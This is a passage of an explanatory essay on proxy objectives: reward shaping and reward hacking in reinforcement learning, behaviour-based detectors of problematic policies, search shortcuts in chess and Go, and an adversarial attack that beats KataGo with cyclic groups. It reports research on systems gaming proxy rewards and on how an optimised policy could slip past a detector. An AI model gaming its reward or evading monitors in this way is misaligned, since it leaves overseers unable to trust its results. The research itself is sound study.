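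*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a fix by Grześ, who set the potential of every final state to zero. The last step of the walk to the sink then subtracts the 5. But all episodes that miss the goal now have the same total return, so the total no longer shows which attempt came closest. The paper's own method keeps non-zero final potentials and recovers the best policy by other means. A non-zero final potential is also harmless in undiscounted tasks where every episode ends in the same state, because it adds the same constant to every return.

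Klassen explains that without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state where rewards stop. This condition fails if the learner can circle forever.

Changing the potential during training can also cause problems. The shaping terms cancel only if the number added on arriving in a state equals the number subtracted on leaving it. A changing potential can still meet this condition if each step subtracts the value that the previous step added. But if a system stores old experience with rewards from an earlier potential and mixes it with new experience, the terms may no longer cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods with adaptive rewards and treats the link between the speed of adaptation and the stability of learning as unresolved.

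Specialists have misjudged such extensions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 for converting any reward that depends only on the current step into a potential-based one, using a potential that also depends on the action and the time. The method was supposed to leave the best policy unchanged, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can change that policy.

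### Looking for a profitable loop

Before any training, a designer can check a shaping reward by adding it up over a loop, a sequence of steps that ends in the state where it began. Ignoring discounting, this sum must be zero for every loop, according to Parr's slides. If it is positive, the learner may repeat the loop instead of doing the task. In one of his examples, a robot footballer given a bonus for getting the ball "vibrates" against it and never tries to score.

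The starting state includes everything that affects later rewards. The CoastRunners boat returns to the same spot and the targets reappear, so it can earn the same points on the next lap. If the targets had not reappeared, a second lap would have earned nothing. Someone could have added up the rewards for one loop in advance for both the bicycle and the boat, though for the boat they would have needed to know that the targets reappear and that three of them were close together in a lagoon.

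Discounting slightly complicates the sum. Even with the potential-based reward, one forward-and-back lap at the start of the ten-step track has a discounted shaping total of 0.199. The lap gives no advantage, because repeating it forever and going straight to the goal both earn 10 in shaping reward. For a potential-based reward, the designer should therefore set γ to 1 when adding up a loop's rewards, or compare repeating the loop forever with going straight to the goal. Parr mentions that engineers sometimes leave the discount factor out of the shaping formula. On the track, shuttling forever then earns about 0.5, against 9.56 for walking to the goal. The distortion is small here, but the theorem no longer applies.

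A negative sum can also do harm. Suppose each step forward adds 1 to the shaping reward and each step back subtracts 2. Moving back and forth then never gains reward, but a route that has to retreat three steps before advancing again receives 3 less than one that doesn't. The learner may therefore settle for a poorer goal that it can reach without retreating.

Language models now write shaping rewards too, and they make the same mistake. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku write reward code for small grid puzzles, such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. One of the two common faults was "reward flooding", in which the learner keeps collecting shaping rewards without finishing the task. In a puzzle with a lava barrier, learners succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping and 38.2% with the model's first attempt at shaping,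 though results varied a good deal between runs.

Wang and colleagues' check flags a short training run if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. The language model then revises its code. On one key-and-door puzzle, learners succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% after such revisions. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the diagnosis, because a prompt that only listed the typical faults recovered much of it. When both methods received the same information at the start, none of six comparisons across three language models and two puzzles remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Wang and colleagues also warn that a one-time bonus, which cannot accumulate, may still change which route the learner prefers.

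If an added reward passes the loop test, the theorem guarantees that it won't change which policy is best under the original reward, but the original reward may itself be wrong. If a city trains its cars on average speed, adding even a perfect potential-based bonus leaves them with the same incentive to block the on-ramp.

The boat is a less clear example of bad shaping than it looks, because the game gave no direct reward for progress. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the best policy. That is true relative to the race the designers had in mind, but the game itself had no correct underlying reward for a better bonus to preserve. Even in the underlying reward, a loop that earns reward repeatedly isn't always a fault, since a delivery robot should be rewarded for every round trip. Before applying the test, the designer has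 to decide which part of the reward expresses the task and which part is only a hint. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, offers eight broader sanity checks.

### Wrong rewards without a loop

Pan and colleagues studied errors in the underlying reward directly. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated environments, trained systems on each proxy, and scored the results on the true reward.

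In the traffic environment, the system sets the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers, where a ramp joins a motorway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the pandemic environment, which uses data from Austin, Texas, it can raise, lower or keep the current level of restrictions each day, on a five-level scale, and it receives test results rather than true infection numbers. In the glucose environment, it chooses an insulin dose for a simulated diabetic patient every five minutes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river shooting enemies.

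The nine proxies fall under the three kinds of error described earlier, which the paper calls misweighting, ontological (one measure of a concept replaces another) and scope errors. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the systems became more capable, and whether behaviour changed abruptly when it did.

| Environment | Kind of error | What the proxy does | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
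|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Misweighting | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
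| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward, four of them abruptly. The five included one of the four misweighted proxies and three of the four ontological ones. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to show that one kind of error is generally worse, and a bad enough weight could do as much damage as a missing term.

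Pan and colleagues measured capability mainly by the size of the neural networks, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In traffic, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy score stayed roughly constant. In the pandemic environment, more testing gave the system better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, the proxy penalised jerky movement too little, and longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it. A proxy that looks harmless as networks grow can therefore still fail with more training.

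Pan and colleagues call the abrupt changes phase transitions. At some network size, the system adopts a different kind of behaviour, and the proxy score rises quickly while the true reward drops. The blocked on-ramp is one example. Someone who extended the trend from small networks alone would have had little warning. Inspecting the rewards would have revealed most of these faults, since the researchers had put them there on purpose, but it was much harder to predict the network size at which a system would start to exploit them.

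Some of the five failures are clearer than others. A passenger stuck on a ramp is plainly worse off. In the pandemic environment, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward includes a political penalty for imposing rules before people can see a reason for them. The glucose result depends even more on whose objective is treated as the true one. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The extra insulin still cost more than it saved, though plenty of patients would choose that treatment anyway.

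One Riverraid proxy worked better than expected. It rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. Some agents, however, found a bug that no one could have discovered by reading the reward rule alone. It freezes the plane at the start of the level while the game runs on, which earns a high proxy reward.

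Pan and colleagues also measured how well each proxy correlated with the true reward, using 30 runs from very early in training and 30 from the point of highest proxy score. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive, even when reward hacking occurred, though it was lower after training. The most highly correlated pairs showed no hacking and the negatively correlated ones showed the most, so the correlation gives some warning. Among the main cases, only speed at the merge had a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one in traffic under a sensible base policy, so even the sign can depend on the policy used to collect the sample.

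### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

A system's behaviour may change abruptly, and nobody can measure the true reward all the time, so it would help to detect such changes from behaviour alone. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this, called Polynomaly. A detector receives one trusted policy, which people have checked and accepted, and must classify an unfamiliar policy as acceptable or problematic. The benchmark contains 74 policies from the traffic and pandemic environments, 38 of them problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the team left out ambiguous cases.

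Their simple detectors let the unfamiliar policy act and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same state. They measure the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, two standard measures of distance between probability distributions, and take either the mean or the range over the run. The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

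| Proxy | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed for commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. On the blocked ramp, the two based on mean distance did little better than guessing. The samples are also small. The first row compares seven problematic policies with three acceptable ones, so a score of 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly.

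These detectors measure how far a policy departs from the trusted one, whether the change is harmful or an improvement. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks with acceptable but not maximal reward, so a policy that drives much better might be flagged just like one that parks on the ramp. Pan and colleagues suggest building a good detector into training to remove unwanted behaviour. They add that the detector would then have to withstand optimisation, because training would push the policy towards behaviour the detector misses.

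## Search shortcuts in chess and Go programs, and the labels they produce

A chess or Go program can't examine every continuation, so programmers write shortcuts that replace part of the search with a faster computation. The shortcut's result is a proxy for the result of the full search. The rules of chess and Go determine the result of each position with best play, so researchers can sometimes check the proxy against the exact answer. An error in the proxy can make the program lose a game. If programmers also use the search scores as labels to train a neural network, the network may learn the error too.

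### Null-move pruning and zugzwang

A traditional chess program searches a set number of plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player, and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. During the search it keeps an upper bound, β, which is the score to which the opponent can already limit the side to move by choosing a different line earlier. If a position proves to be worth β or more to that side, the opponent will avoid it, so the program can abandon the branch without working out the exact score.

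Null-move pruning is a cheap way to reach that conclusion. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2002), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, describe the standard procedure:

1. If the side to move is not in check, and the previous move was not a pass, let it pass.
2. Search the resulting position to a reduced depth. With *d* plies left, search only *d* − *R* − 1 plies, where *R* is usually 2, and test only whether the score reaches β.
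3. If it does, cut the branch without trying any legal move.
4. If it doesn't, search the legal moves as usual.

With ten plies left and *R* = 2, the program searches the pass to a depth of 7, whereas it would search each legal move to a depth of 9.

The design assumption is that the best legal move is always at least as good as passing. The score after a pass is then a lower bound on the position's value, so if that score reaches β, the program can safely stop searching the position. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move leaves the side to move worse off than passing would. Zugzwang is rare in the middle of a game but fairly common in endings, especially when a side has only its king and pawns.

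The chess programmer H. G. Muller gives a simple example in Abildskov's forum thread *Endgame recognition* (2021). White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5, and it is White's turn. The pawns block each other, and each king guards its own pawn while attacking the opponent's. White's king has to move and can't guard e4 from any square it can reach, so Black takes the pawn and wins.

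If White could pass, Black's king would have to give way instead, and White would take on e5 and win. Null-move pruning lets White make this illegal pass but doesn't let Black pass in reply, so it finds a win for White and cuts the branch with the opposite of the correct result. Searching deeper doesn't help, because White does win after the pass.

### Locating and repairing the error

Programmers can predict roughly where the assumption will fail, because zugzwang is most common when few pieces remain, so they switch null-move pruning off depending on the material left. One contributor to Abildskov's thread allows it only if the side to move has at least one piece besides its king and pawns. Muller suggests the stricter condition of having a bishop, rook or queen, since knights and pawns alone leave too much risk. Material is still a proxy for the absence of zugzwang, and Muller adds that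 even his rule will occasionally lose a game, when a bishop has to guard two pawns in different directions and any move abandons one of them.

Verified null-move pruning checks the result of a pass against real moves before pruning. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu developed it from suggestions by earlier programmers. If the score after a pass reaches β, the program shortens the remaining search by one ply and tries the legal moves. If one of them also reaches β, the program prunes the branch. If none does, passing was better than every legal move, so the program treats the position as a zugzwang, restores the missing ply and searches again.

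To save time, the program goes back to making immediate cuts inside the branch it is checking, so it can still miss a zugzwang further down. Muller points out that a shortened search can also fail in an ending with a king and one pawn against a king, because the difference between winning and drawing may not show until the pawn promotes, which is often too deep for the search to reach. He recommends switching off null-move pruning in pawn endings unless the evaluation function already gives the correct outcome.

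David-Tabibi and Netanyahu tested their method in a research program called Genesis. The table shows how many positions each version solved and, for two of the test sets, how many positions it examined in the search.

| Test | Standard, *R* = 1 | Standard, *R* = 2 | Standard, *R* = 3 | Verified, *R* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 tactical puzzles, 10 plies: solved | 71 | 66 | 65 | 71 |
| Positions examined (billions) | 11.04 | 1.89 | 0.86 | 1.45 |
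| 999 winning sacrifices, 10 plies: solved | not tested | 850 | 849 | 866 |
| Positions examined (billions) | not tested | 11.58 | 4.87 | 7.89 |
| 434 mates in four, 8 plies: solved | 433 | 385 | 379 | 431 |
| 353 mates in five, 10 plies: solved | 347 | 292 | 286 | 340 |

The verified version solved nearly as many mates and puzzles as the very slow *R* = 1 version, with a far smaller search. Its search also became smaller relative to that of *R* = 2 as depth increased. On 869 middlegame positions searched to 11 plies, it examined 51 billion positions, compared with 105 billion for *R* = 2. It did less well at shallower depths, examining about 16% more positions than *R* = 2 on the sacrifices at 8 plies and solving 60 of the tactical puzzles at 9 plies, compared with 62 for *R* = 2.

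David-Tabibi and Netanyahu excluded every position in which either side had only a king and pawns, because they considered it obvious that their method would do better there. These figures therefore don't measure how well verification repairs zugzwang. They measure a different weakness of the shortcut, the horizon effect, in which a shortened search stops just before a threat arrives. In 100 games against *R* = 2, the verified version scored 68.5 points. That is well beyond chance, since the standard error is at most 5 points, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better tactics and how much from better handling of zugzwang.

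### Random playouts in Go

Before neural networks became standard, the leading Go programs judged a position by playouts. They finished the game many times with fast, partly random moves for both sides, and used the share of wins to estimate the position's value, as a value head does today. Hand-written rules and patterns guided the moves, for instance by favouring those that saved stones in danger of capture. The method relies on the two sides' mistakes roughly cancelling, so that the side that should win wins most of the playouts.

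Seki violates this assumption. In a simple seki, a black group and a white group have no eyes and share their last two liberties. If either player fills one of them, that player's own group has a single liberty left and the opponent captures it. Both players should therefore leave the groups alone, and both groups live. But a playout with no rule against filling a shared liberty will sooner or later do so, and one of the groups dies.

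Playouts are also inaccurate on boards where a player has two safe groups. Suppose White wins if both groups live, which any competent player could ensure, but each group survives in only 60% of playouts. If the two fights are independent, White wins 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the playouts, and the program rates Black as ahead. Each group would have to survive in about 71% of playouts for White to win half of them. Tree search can correct the error if it resolves both fights before the playouts begin, but that usually requires too deep a tree.

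In 2010, a version of the program Fuego played Black against the professional Ping-Chiang Chou in Barcelona. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (Huang and Müller, 2013) reports that for the professional, the game was effectively over at move 12, when White had two safe groups. Fuego kept estimating its chances at close to 50% for another thirty moves.

Huang and Müller then tested ten leading programs on small 9-by-9 boards, increasing the playouts per move from 1,000 to 128,000. Each program had to find a winning move for White in 33 positions with a seki. Zen and Steenvreter solved all 33 at their best, The Many Faces of Go solved 32 and Crazy Stone 30. All four had a lot of Go knowledge built in. Fuego, whose playouts included no knowledge of seki, failed in about half the cases. Extra playouts helped most programs only slightly, though Aya improved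 from 27 to 32.

The two-safe-groups test had 15 positions, all intended as losses for Black, and seven of the programs could report their estimate of Black's chances of winning. Most of the seven estimated those chances at above 50% in more than half the positions. With a pass mark of 30% or less, Fuego passed none, even with 128,000 playouts, and Gomorra passed only one. Zen did much better than the others, solving most of the positions. Its developers have described its playouts as slow and well informed.

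To isolate the cause, Huang and Müller made two further versions of each position by adding stones that left one of the white groups secure even in random play. Most programs did much better when only one fight remained, which supports the explanation that the errors multiply. Aya still did rather poorly. One of the original 15 positions, the second test case, was flawed because Black can kill a white group and win, so a program that favoured Black there was right. Removing this case does not change the overall pattern.

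### Bias and average error

More playouts didn't cure these errors because averaging removes only random error. If a program runs *N* independent playouts, the mean squared error of its estimate is

(average playout result − true value)² + (variance of one playout) / N.

The right-hand term shrinks as *N* grows, but the left-hand term, the squared bias, stays the same. In *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, Silver and Tesauro (2009) therefore distinguish a strong playout policy, which makes small mistakes, from a balanced one, whose mistakes may be large but cancel out on average.

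They illustrate this with an artificial game of 100 moves whose true value is 0. In one version, one player loses 0.1 points per move on average and the other loses 0.2, so over 50 moves each the result drifts by 50 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 5 points. In the other version, both players lose 0.5 points per move, so the drift is zero. Single playouts then vary by about 5 points, but the average of 30 is typically off by only 0.9, so the much weaker players give a more accurate evaluation.

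Silver and Tesauro also trained playout policies for Go on tiny boards, some to win games and others to be balanced. The table gives each policy's Elo rating when it played alone and when it supplied the playouts for a simple search. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

| Playout policy | 5×5, alone | 5×5, in search | 6×6, alone | 6×6, in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
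| Uniformly random | 0 | 1031 | 0 | 970 |
| Trained to win, 20,000 games | 816 | 1234 | 531 | 1104 |
| Trained to win, 100,000 games | 947 | 1159 | 850 | 1023 |
| Trained for balance | 719 | 1367 | 658 | 1301 |

Between 20,000 and 100,000 games, the policy trained to win played better on its own but performed worse when used in the search. This resembles the rise and fall of true reward described earlier, with playing strength as the proxy and search performance as the true objective.

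The training objective averages the squared bias over a sample of positions, so a large bias in a rare structure such as a seki adds little to it and can remain after training. The target values also came from deep searches by Fuego, whose playouts were themselves biased. Huang, Coulom and Lin (2010), in *CG2010 Simulation Balancing*, later made the method work on 9-by-9 boards in a full program, Erica. Erica analysed positions itself to produce the target values, so it no longer needed an outside expert, but errors in its analysis could enter the targets.

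Other evidence on bias is less clear. In *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go*, Fernando and Müller (2013) hypothesized that avoiding systematic bias matters much more than keeping error low. They did not test this directly, but they tested a related idea by counting blunders, which are moves that change who should win. An even number of blunders leaves the original winner ahead, so policies that often make an even number should work well in a search.

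They found no appreciable correlation. With Fuego's default playouts, 72 of 100 games had an even number of blunders. Removing the rule for saving stones in danger of capture raised that to 85, but a search using the modified playouts won only 18% of its games against the default version. This was partly because both sides often overlooked the same vital move many times in a row, so it was largely chance whether the number of blunders was even. The average number of points lost per move predicted search strength better, though imperfectly. The size of errors therefore still matters, and the evidence for putting bias first comes mainly from Silver and Tesauro's experiments on small boards.

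### When search scores become labels

Bias matters for the same reason when a network learns from search scores. Suppose the label for a position is *V* + *b* + ε, where *V* is the true value, *b* is an error shared by all similar positions, and ε is random noise that averages to zero. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict the average label, which is *V* + *b*. Training on more positions of the same kind averages out the noise but not the shared error.

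A chess fortress could produce such an error. In a fortress, the side with less material has a defence that the opponent can't break, so the game is a draw. A search that looks only moderately far ahead still counts the extra material and may label the position as three pawns better for the attacker. If the search labels most fortresses this way, the network will learn to overrate them too.

In August 2020, the open-source chess program Stockfish adopted a neural network trained on search scores. Until then it had relied on an evaluation function that experts wrote by hand. The network, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network", was small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. According to the developers' announcement, its training data consisted of evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth". In two large sets of test games, the network gained about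 90 Elo over the hand-written evaluation.

The labels for the early networks presumably combined the hand-written evaluation with the shortcuts used in the search. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) notes that these shortcuts include forward pruning. Null-move pruning is one type of forward pruning. Errors from either the evaluation or the shortcuts could therefore have entered the labels. The 90-point gain doesn't rule this out. A search score contains information from several moves ahead, so a network that learns to predict it can be much better than the hand-written evaluation on typical positions and still share that evaluation's mistakes on unusual ones.

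### The hybrid evaluation

On the day the network became part of the main Stockfish program, a contributor known as MJZ1977 (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, restricted it to positions with fairly balanced material and kept the hand-written evaluation for the rest. According to *Stockfish NNUE* on the Chess Programming Wiki, this made the program up to 10% faster and gained about 20 Elo.

MJZ1977 gives speed as the reason the hybrid skipped the network in unbalanced positions. The network took longer to compute, and a rough answer was good enough when one side was far ahead. The hybrid is therefore poor evidence that the network had inherited any inaccuracy in those positions.

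In April 2021, Stockfish's developers made another exception, this time for accuracy. They went back to using the hand-written evaluation for endings with a bishop and pawns against pawns. In a note reproduced by Chess Engines Diary (2021), they described the network as "incapable of recognizing trivially drawn bishop endgames". In one such ending, White has a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, but the bishop can't control the corner square where the pawn would promote. If Black's king reaches that corner, White can't drive it out, so the game is a draw despite White's extra bishop. Stockfish had been trading winning advantages for draws like this.

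This failure on a particular structure is evidence against the idea that the network simply inherited errors from its labels. The hand-written evaluation handled these endings well enough for the developers to bring it back, so labels derived from it were probably right. The network may instead have failed to learn what the labels showed. In *Are hybrid approaches stronger than pure nnue?*, a developers' discussion started by Birchfield (2021), one programmer suggests that such networks have trouble learning scaling factors, which are rules that shrink an otherwise large advantage towards zero when a particular structure is present.

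The network may also have seen too few of these endings. The developers call them "ubiquitous" in chess analysis, but that doesn't show how common they were in the training data. The developers fixed the play by bypassing the network, which didn't identify the cause.

In July 2023 the developers removed the hand-written evaluation altogether. It made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code and was by then used only for positions where a material advantage had nearly decided the game. In the note accompanying the change, reproduced in Chess Engines Diary's *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), they estimated a loss of about 2 Elo, based on three tests of 100,000 games each. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the hand-written evaluation, added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions. According to a reply in a Lichess (2024) discussion, the program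 chose between the two networks by material alone, so it still relied on a hand-made rule.

### Looking for inherited errors

The source of the labels had also changed by then. For Stockfish 14, released in July 2021, the developers used billions of positions from the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. By 2026, the developers of Stockfish 18 could train on more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. Leela produces these labels without Stockfish's null-move pruning or hand-written evaluation, but they can contain Leela's mistakes.

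Tablebases list the correct result of every chess position with up to seven pieces, so errors in these endings can be measured exactly. Sadmine and colleagues checked the moves chosen by the raw networks of Stockfish 15.1 and Leela against these tables, counting a mistake whenever a move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Stockfish's network made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela's.

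The averages combine endings with very different error rates. With a bishop and knight against a pawn, Stockfish's network chose a losing move in 7.5% of the drawn positions. With a queen and rook against a pawn, it failed to keep the win in 0.26% of the winning positions. The pawn was under attack in 87% of those mistakes, compared with 57.5% of the positions the network played correctly. In the four endings where Sadmine and colleagues added a small search of up to 400 positions, both programs made far fewer mistakes.

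The errors cluster in particular structures, as inherited errors would, but errors that arise in learning can cluster too. Sadmine and colleagues didn't compare the mistakes with the training labels. They generated positions by placing pieces in every legal arrangement, rather than taking them from games. They also set both programs to a rating of 2850, well below Stockfish's full strength, which may have caused some of the mistakes.

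Fortresses are harder to measure because they often have too many pieces for the tablebases. Stockfish 18's developers report that it evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions, but give no figures. They attribute this to improvements in the search, including a method that adjusts evaluations using patterns found during the search. Such adjustments can compensate for a network's error whatever its cause.

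To measure how many errors a network inherited from its labels, researchers could run the original labelling search on positions whose true result they know, and check whether the network errs more often where the label was wrong than in similar positions where it was right. They could then correct the wrong labels, retrain the network and see whether the errors disappear. Stockfish's early networks plausibly inherited errors from search shortcuts, but no published study appears to have measured how many.

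## Cyclic groups in Go: testing whether hand-made signals are to blame

Go is a better game than chess for testing whether hand-made signals cause rare failures. KataGo, which has more hand-made parts than most programs of its type, misjudges one unusual kind of position so badly that a very weak opponent can beat it. Other Go programs have fewer hand-made parts or a different kind of network, so researchers can check whether they misjudge the same positions.

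### What KataGo's hand-made parts contributed

According to Wu, KataGo's network receives the board as 18 grids of yes-or-no values. Nine record plain facts, such as the positions of the stones, the locations of the last five moves and the moves that would illegally repeat a position. Code computes the other nine, of which three mark low liberty counts, four concern ladders and two mark pass-alive areas. KataGo's other hand-made parts include the ownership and score targets and the modified scoring rule.

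Wu added two small aids that end games sooner. After several passes in a row, neither player may move inside pass-alive territory. A tiny bonus also favours passing when playing on would lead to the same score.

To measure what each technique was worth, Wu trained networks without it for about two days and rated them in games against other versions.

| Part removed | Elo after about two days | Slowdown |
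|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | – |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65 |
| Layers that share board-wide averages and maxima | 1153 | 1.60 |
| Go-specific input features and the two aids for ending games | 1168 | 1.55 |
| Varying the amount of search from move to move | 1242 | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30 |
| Forced visits, with their later removal from the label | 1276 | 1.25 |

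A slowdown of 1.65 means the network without ownership and score targets needed about 1.65 times as much computation to reach the same strength. With a gap of 190 Elo points, the full version would score about 75% against it. Wu warns that the factors are approximate and would probably differ in a full-length run, but both kinds of Go-specific help clearly sped up learning.

These ratings barely measure how well a network plays rare positions. Suppose some structure decides one game in a thousand, and a network loses all of those games instead of half. Its expected score falls by 0.05 percentage points, or about a third of an Elo point, and this loss disappears if its opponent has the same weakness. When Wu matched KataGo against ELF OpenGo, another strong Go program, over 400 games, the margin of error was 36 points.

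Wu ran these comparisons in 2019, three years before anyone published the attack described below. Nobody appears to have tested the stripped-down networks on the positions the attack exploits, though this would be the most direct test of whether the hand-made parts matter.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. During its tree search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

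The adversary started from a random network and would have lost nearly every game against KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early, weaker version of KataGo, then against stronger versions with more search as it improved. The adversary also used KataGo's own hand-made auxiliary targets, which helped it learn even from games it lost.

In a typical game, the adversary places a group in an area that KataGo is likely to control. KataGo surrounds the group, joining its own stones into a closed ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties one by one. KataGo could still save the ring, for instance by capturing some of the surrounding stones, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

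In one annotated game from *Positional adversarial training*, a web page from the same research project, the danger lasted more than 100 moves. KataGo had loosely encircled the inner group by about move 98. It could still have escaped at move 210, but it lost the ring at move 217. KataGo examined 65,536 positions, or visits, before every move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it used 10 million visits per move. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

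Amateurs beat the adversary with ordinary play, so its wins over KataGo must come from a specific weakness in that program, not from general skill at Go. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method and used it to beat several of the strongest programs without a computer's help.

More search gives limited help because the same network guides the search. If the value head rates the ring as safe and the policy head gives the rescuing moves a low probability, most visits go to other parts of the board. The adversary also tends to give its surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so KataGo has to look further ahead to find the capture in time to prevent it.

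### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu, who wrote KataGo, proposed an explanation in a 2023 online discussion. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer updates a point on the board using only the three-by-three block of points around it. Information therefore travels one point per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. To judge how many liberties a long group has, the network must gather information about them along the stones.

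Wu suggests the network learns to pass counts from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of three liberties from the east and has one liberty of its own, it sends a count of four to the west. Other counts travel in the opposite direction. The group's total at any stone is then the stone's own liberties plus the counts that arrive from each side.

This works if the group is shaped like a tree, where any branches end without rejoining. In a ring, the counts have no end to stop at, so they can keep going around.

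Suppose 16 black stones form a ring along the edge of a five-by-five square. White holds the points just inside the ring and all the points just outside it, except the one next to the middle stone of each side, so the ring has four liberties. The top-left corner stone has none of its own, so it depends on the counts that arrive from its two neighbours. In either direction, the nearest liberty is two stones away and the others follow at intervals of four.

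For comparison, we can break the ring into an open chain by replacing the black stone in the opposite corner with a white one. The chain has 15 stones and the same four liberties. White's inner stones remain surrounded, because they touch the new white stone only diagonally. The table shows the total at the top-left corner after different numbers of rounds, if every count moves one stone per round.

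| Rounds | Total in the closed ring | Total in the open chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 14 | 8 | 4 |
| 30 | 16 | 4 |

Both totals are correct after six rounds. Nothing more arrives in the chain, but in the ring each count continues past the far side and reaches the corner again from the other direction, so after 14 rounds the corner stone has counted every liberty twice. A group with 16 liberties would be safe, but White needs only four unanswered moves to capture this one.

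A real network may not follow this arithmetic. The 40-block network that Wang and colleagues attacked has about 80 such layers, easily enough to overcount, but it could learn to stop adding early. To count correctly on every shape, it would have to keep track of where each liberty came from or which stones it had already counted. Wu argues that this takes more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn, so training is unlikely to produce it while large rings are so rare.

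According to Wu, small rings cause no trouble because a few layers are enough to cover eight stones around a one-point eye, and such shapes appear constantly. He estimates that large rings whose owner has no other way to keep them alive occur in less than 0.1% of games. At that rate, fewer than 4,200 of the 4.2 million games in KataGo's original training run would have contained one. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news.

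Wu was more than 70% confident that the combination of a convolutional network and scarce data is the main reason for the failure, even if he had the details wrong. His best evidence came from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, as in the 15-stone chain above, KataGo no longer misjudged the position. It made no consistent difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the inner group.

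Another participant doubted that this was the full explanation, since KataGo solves simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one. The edits are strong evidence that the closed ring triggers the error, but weaker evidence that the network passes liberty counts along the stones, because another way of judging whether a group is safe could also fail on a ring.

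Looking inside the network could settle this. A researcher in the same discussion had studied the policy network of Leela Zero, another open-source Go program, but had not looked at this attack. A group that worked on a related liberty-counting problem had made little progress. No later published study appears to have traced how a Go network evaluates these rings, so Wu's mechanism remains a plausible guess.

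### Programs with fewer hand-made parts

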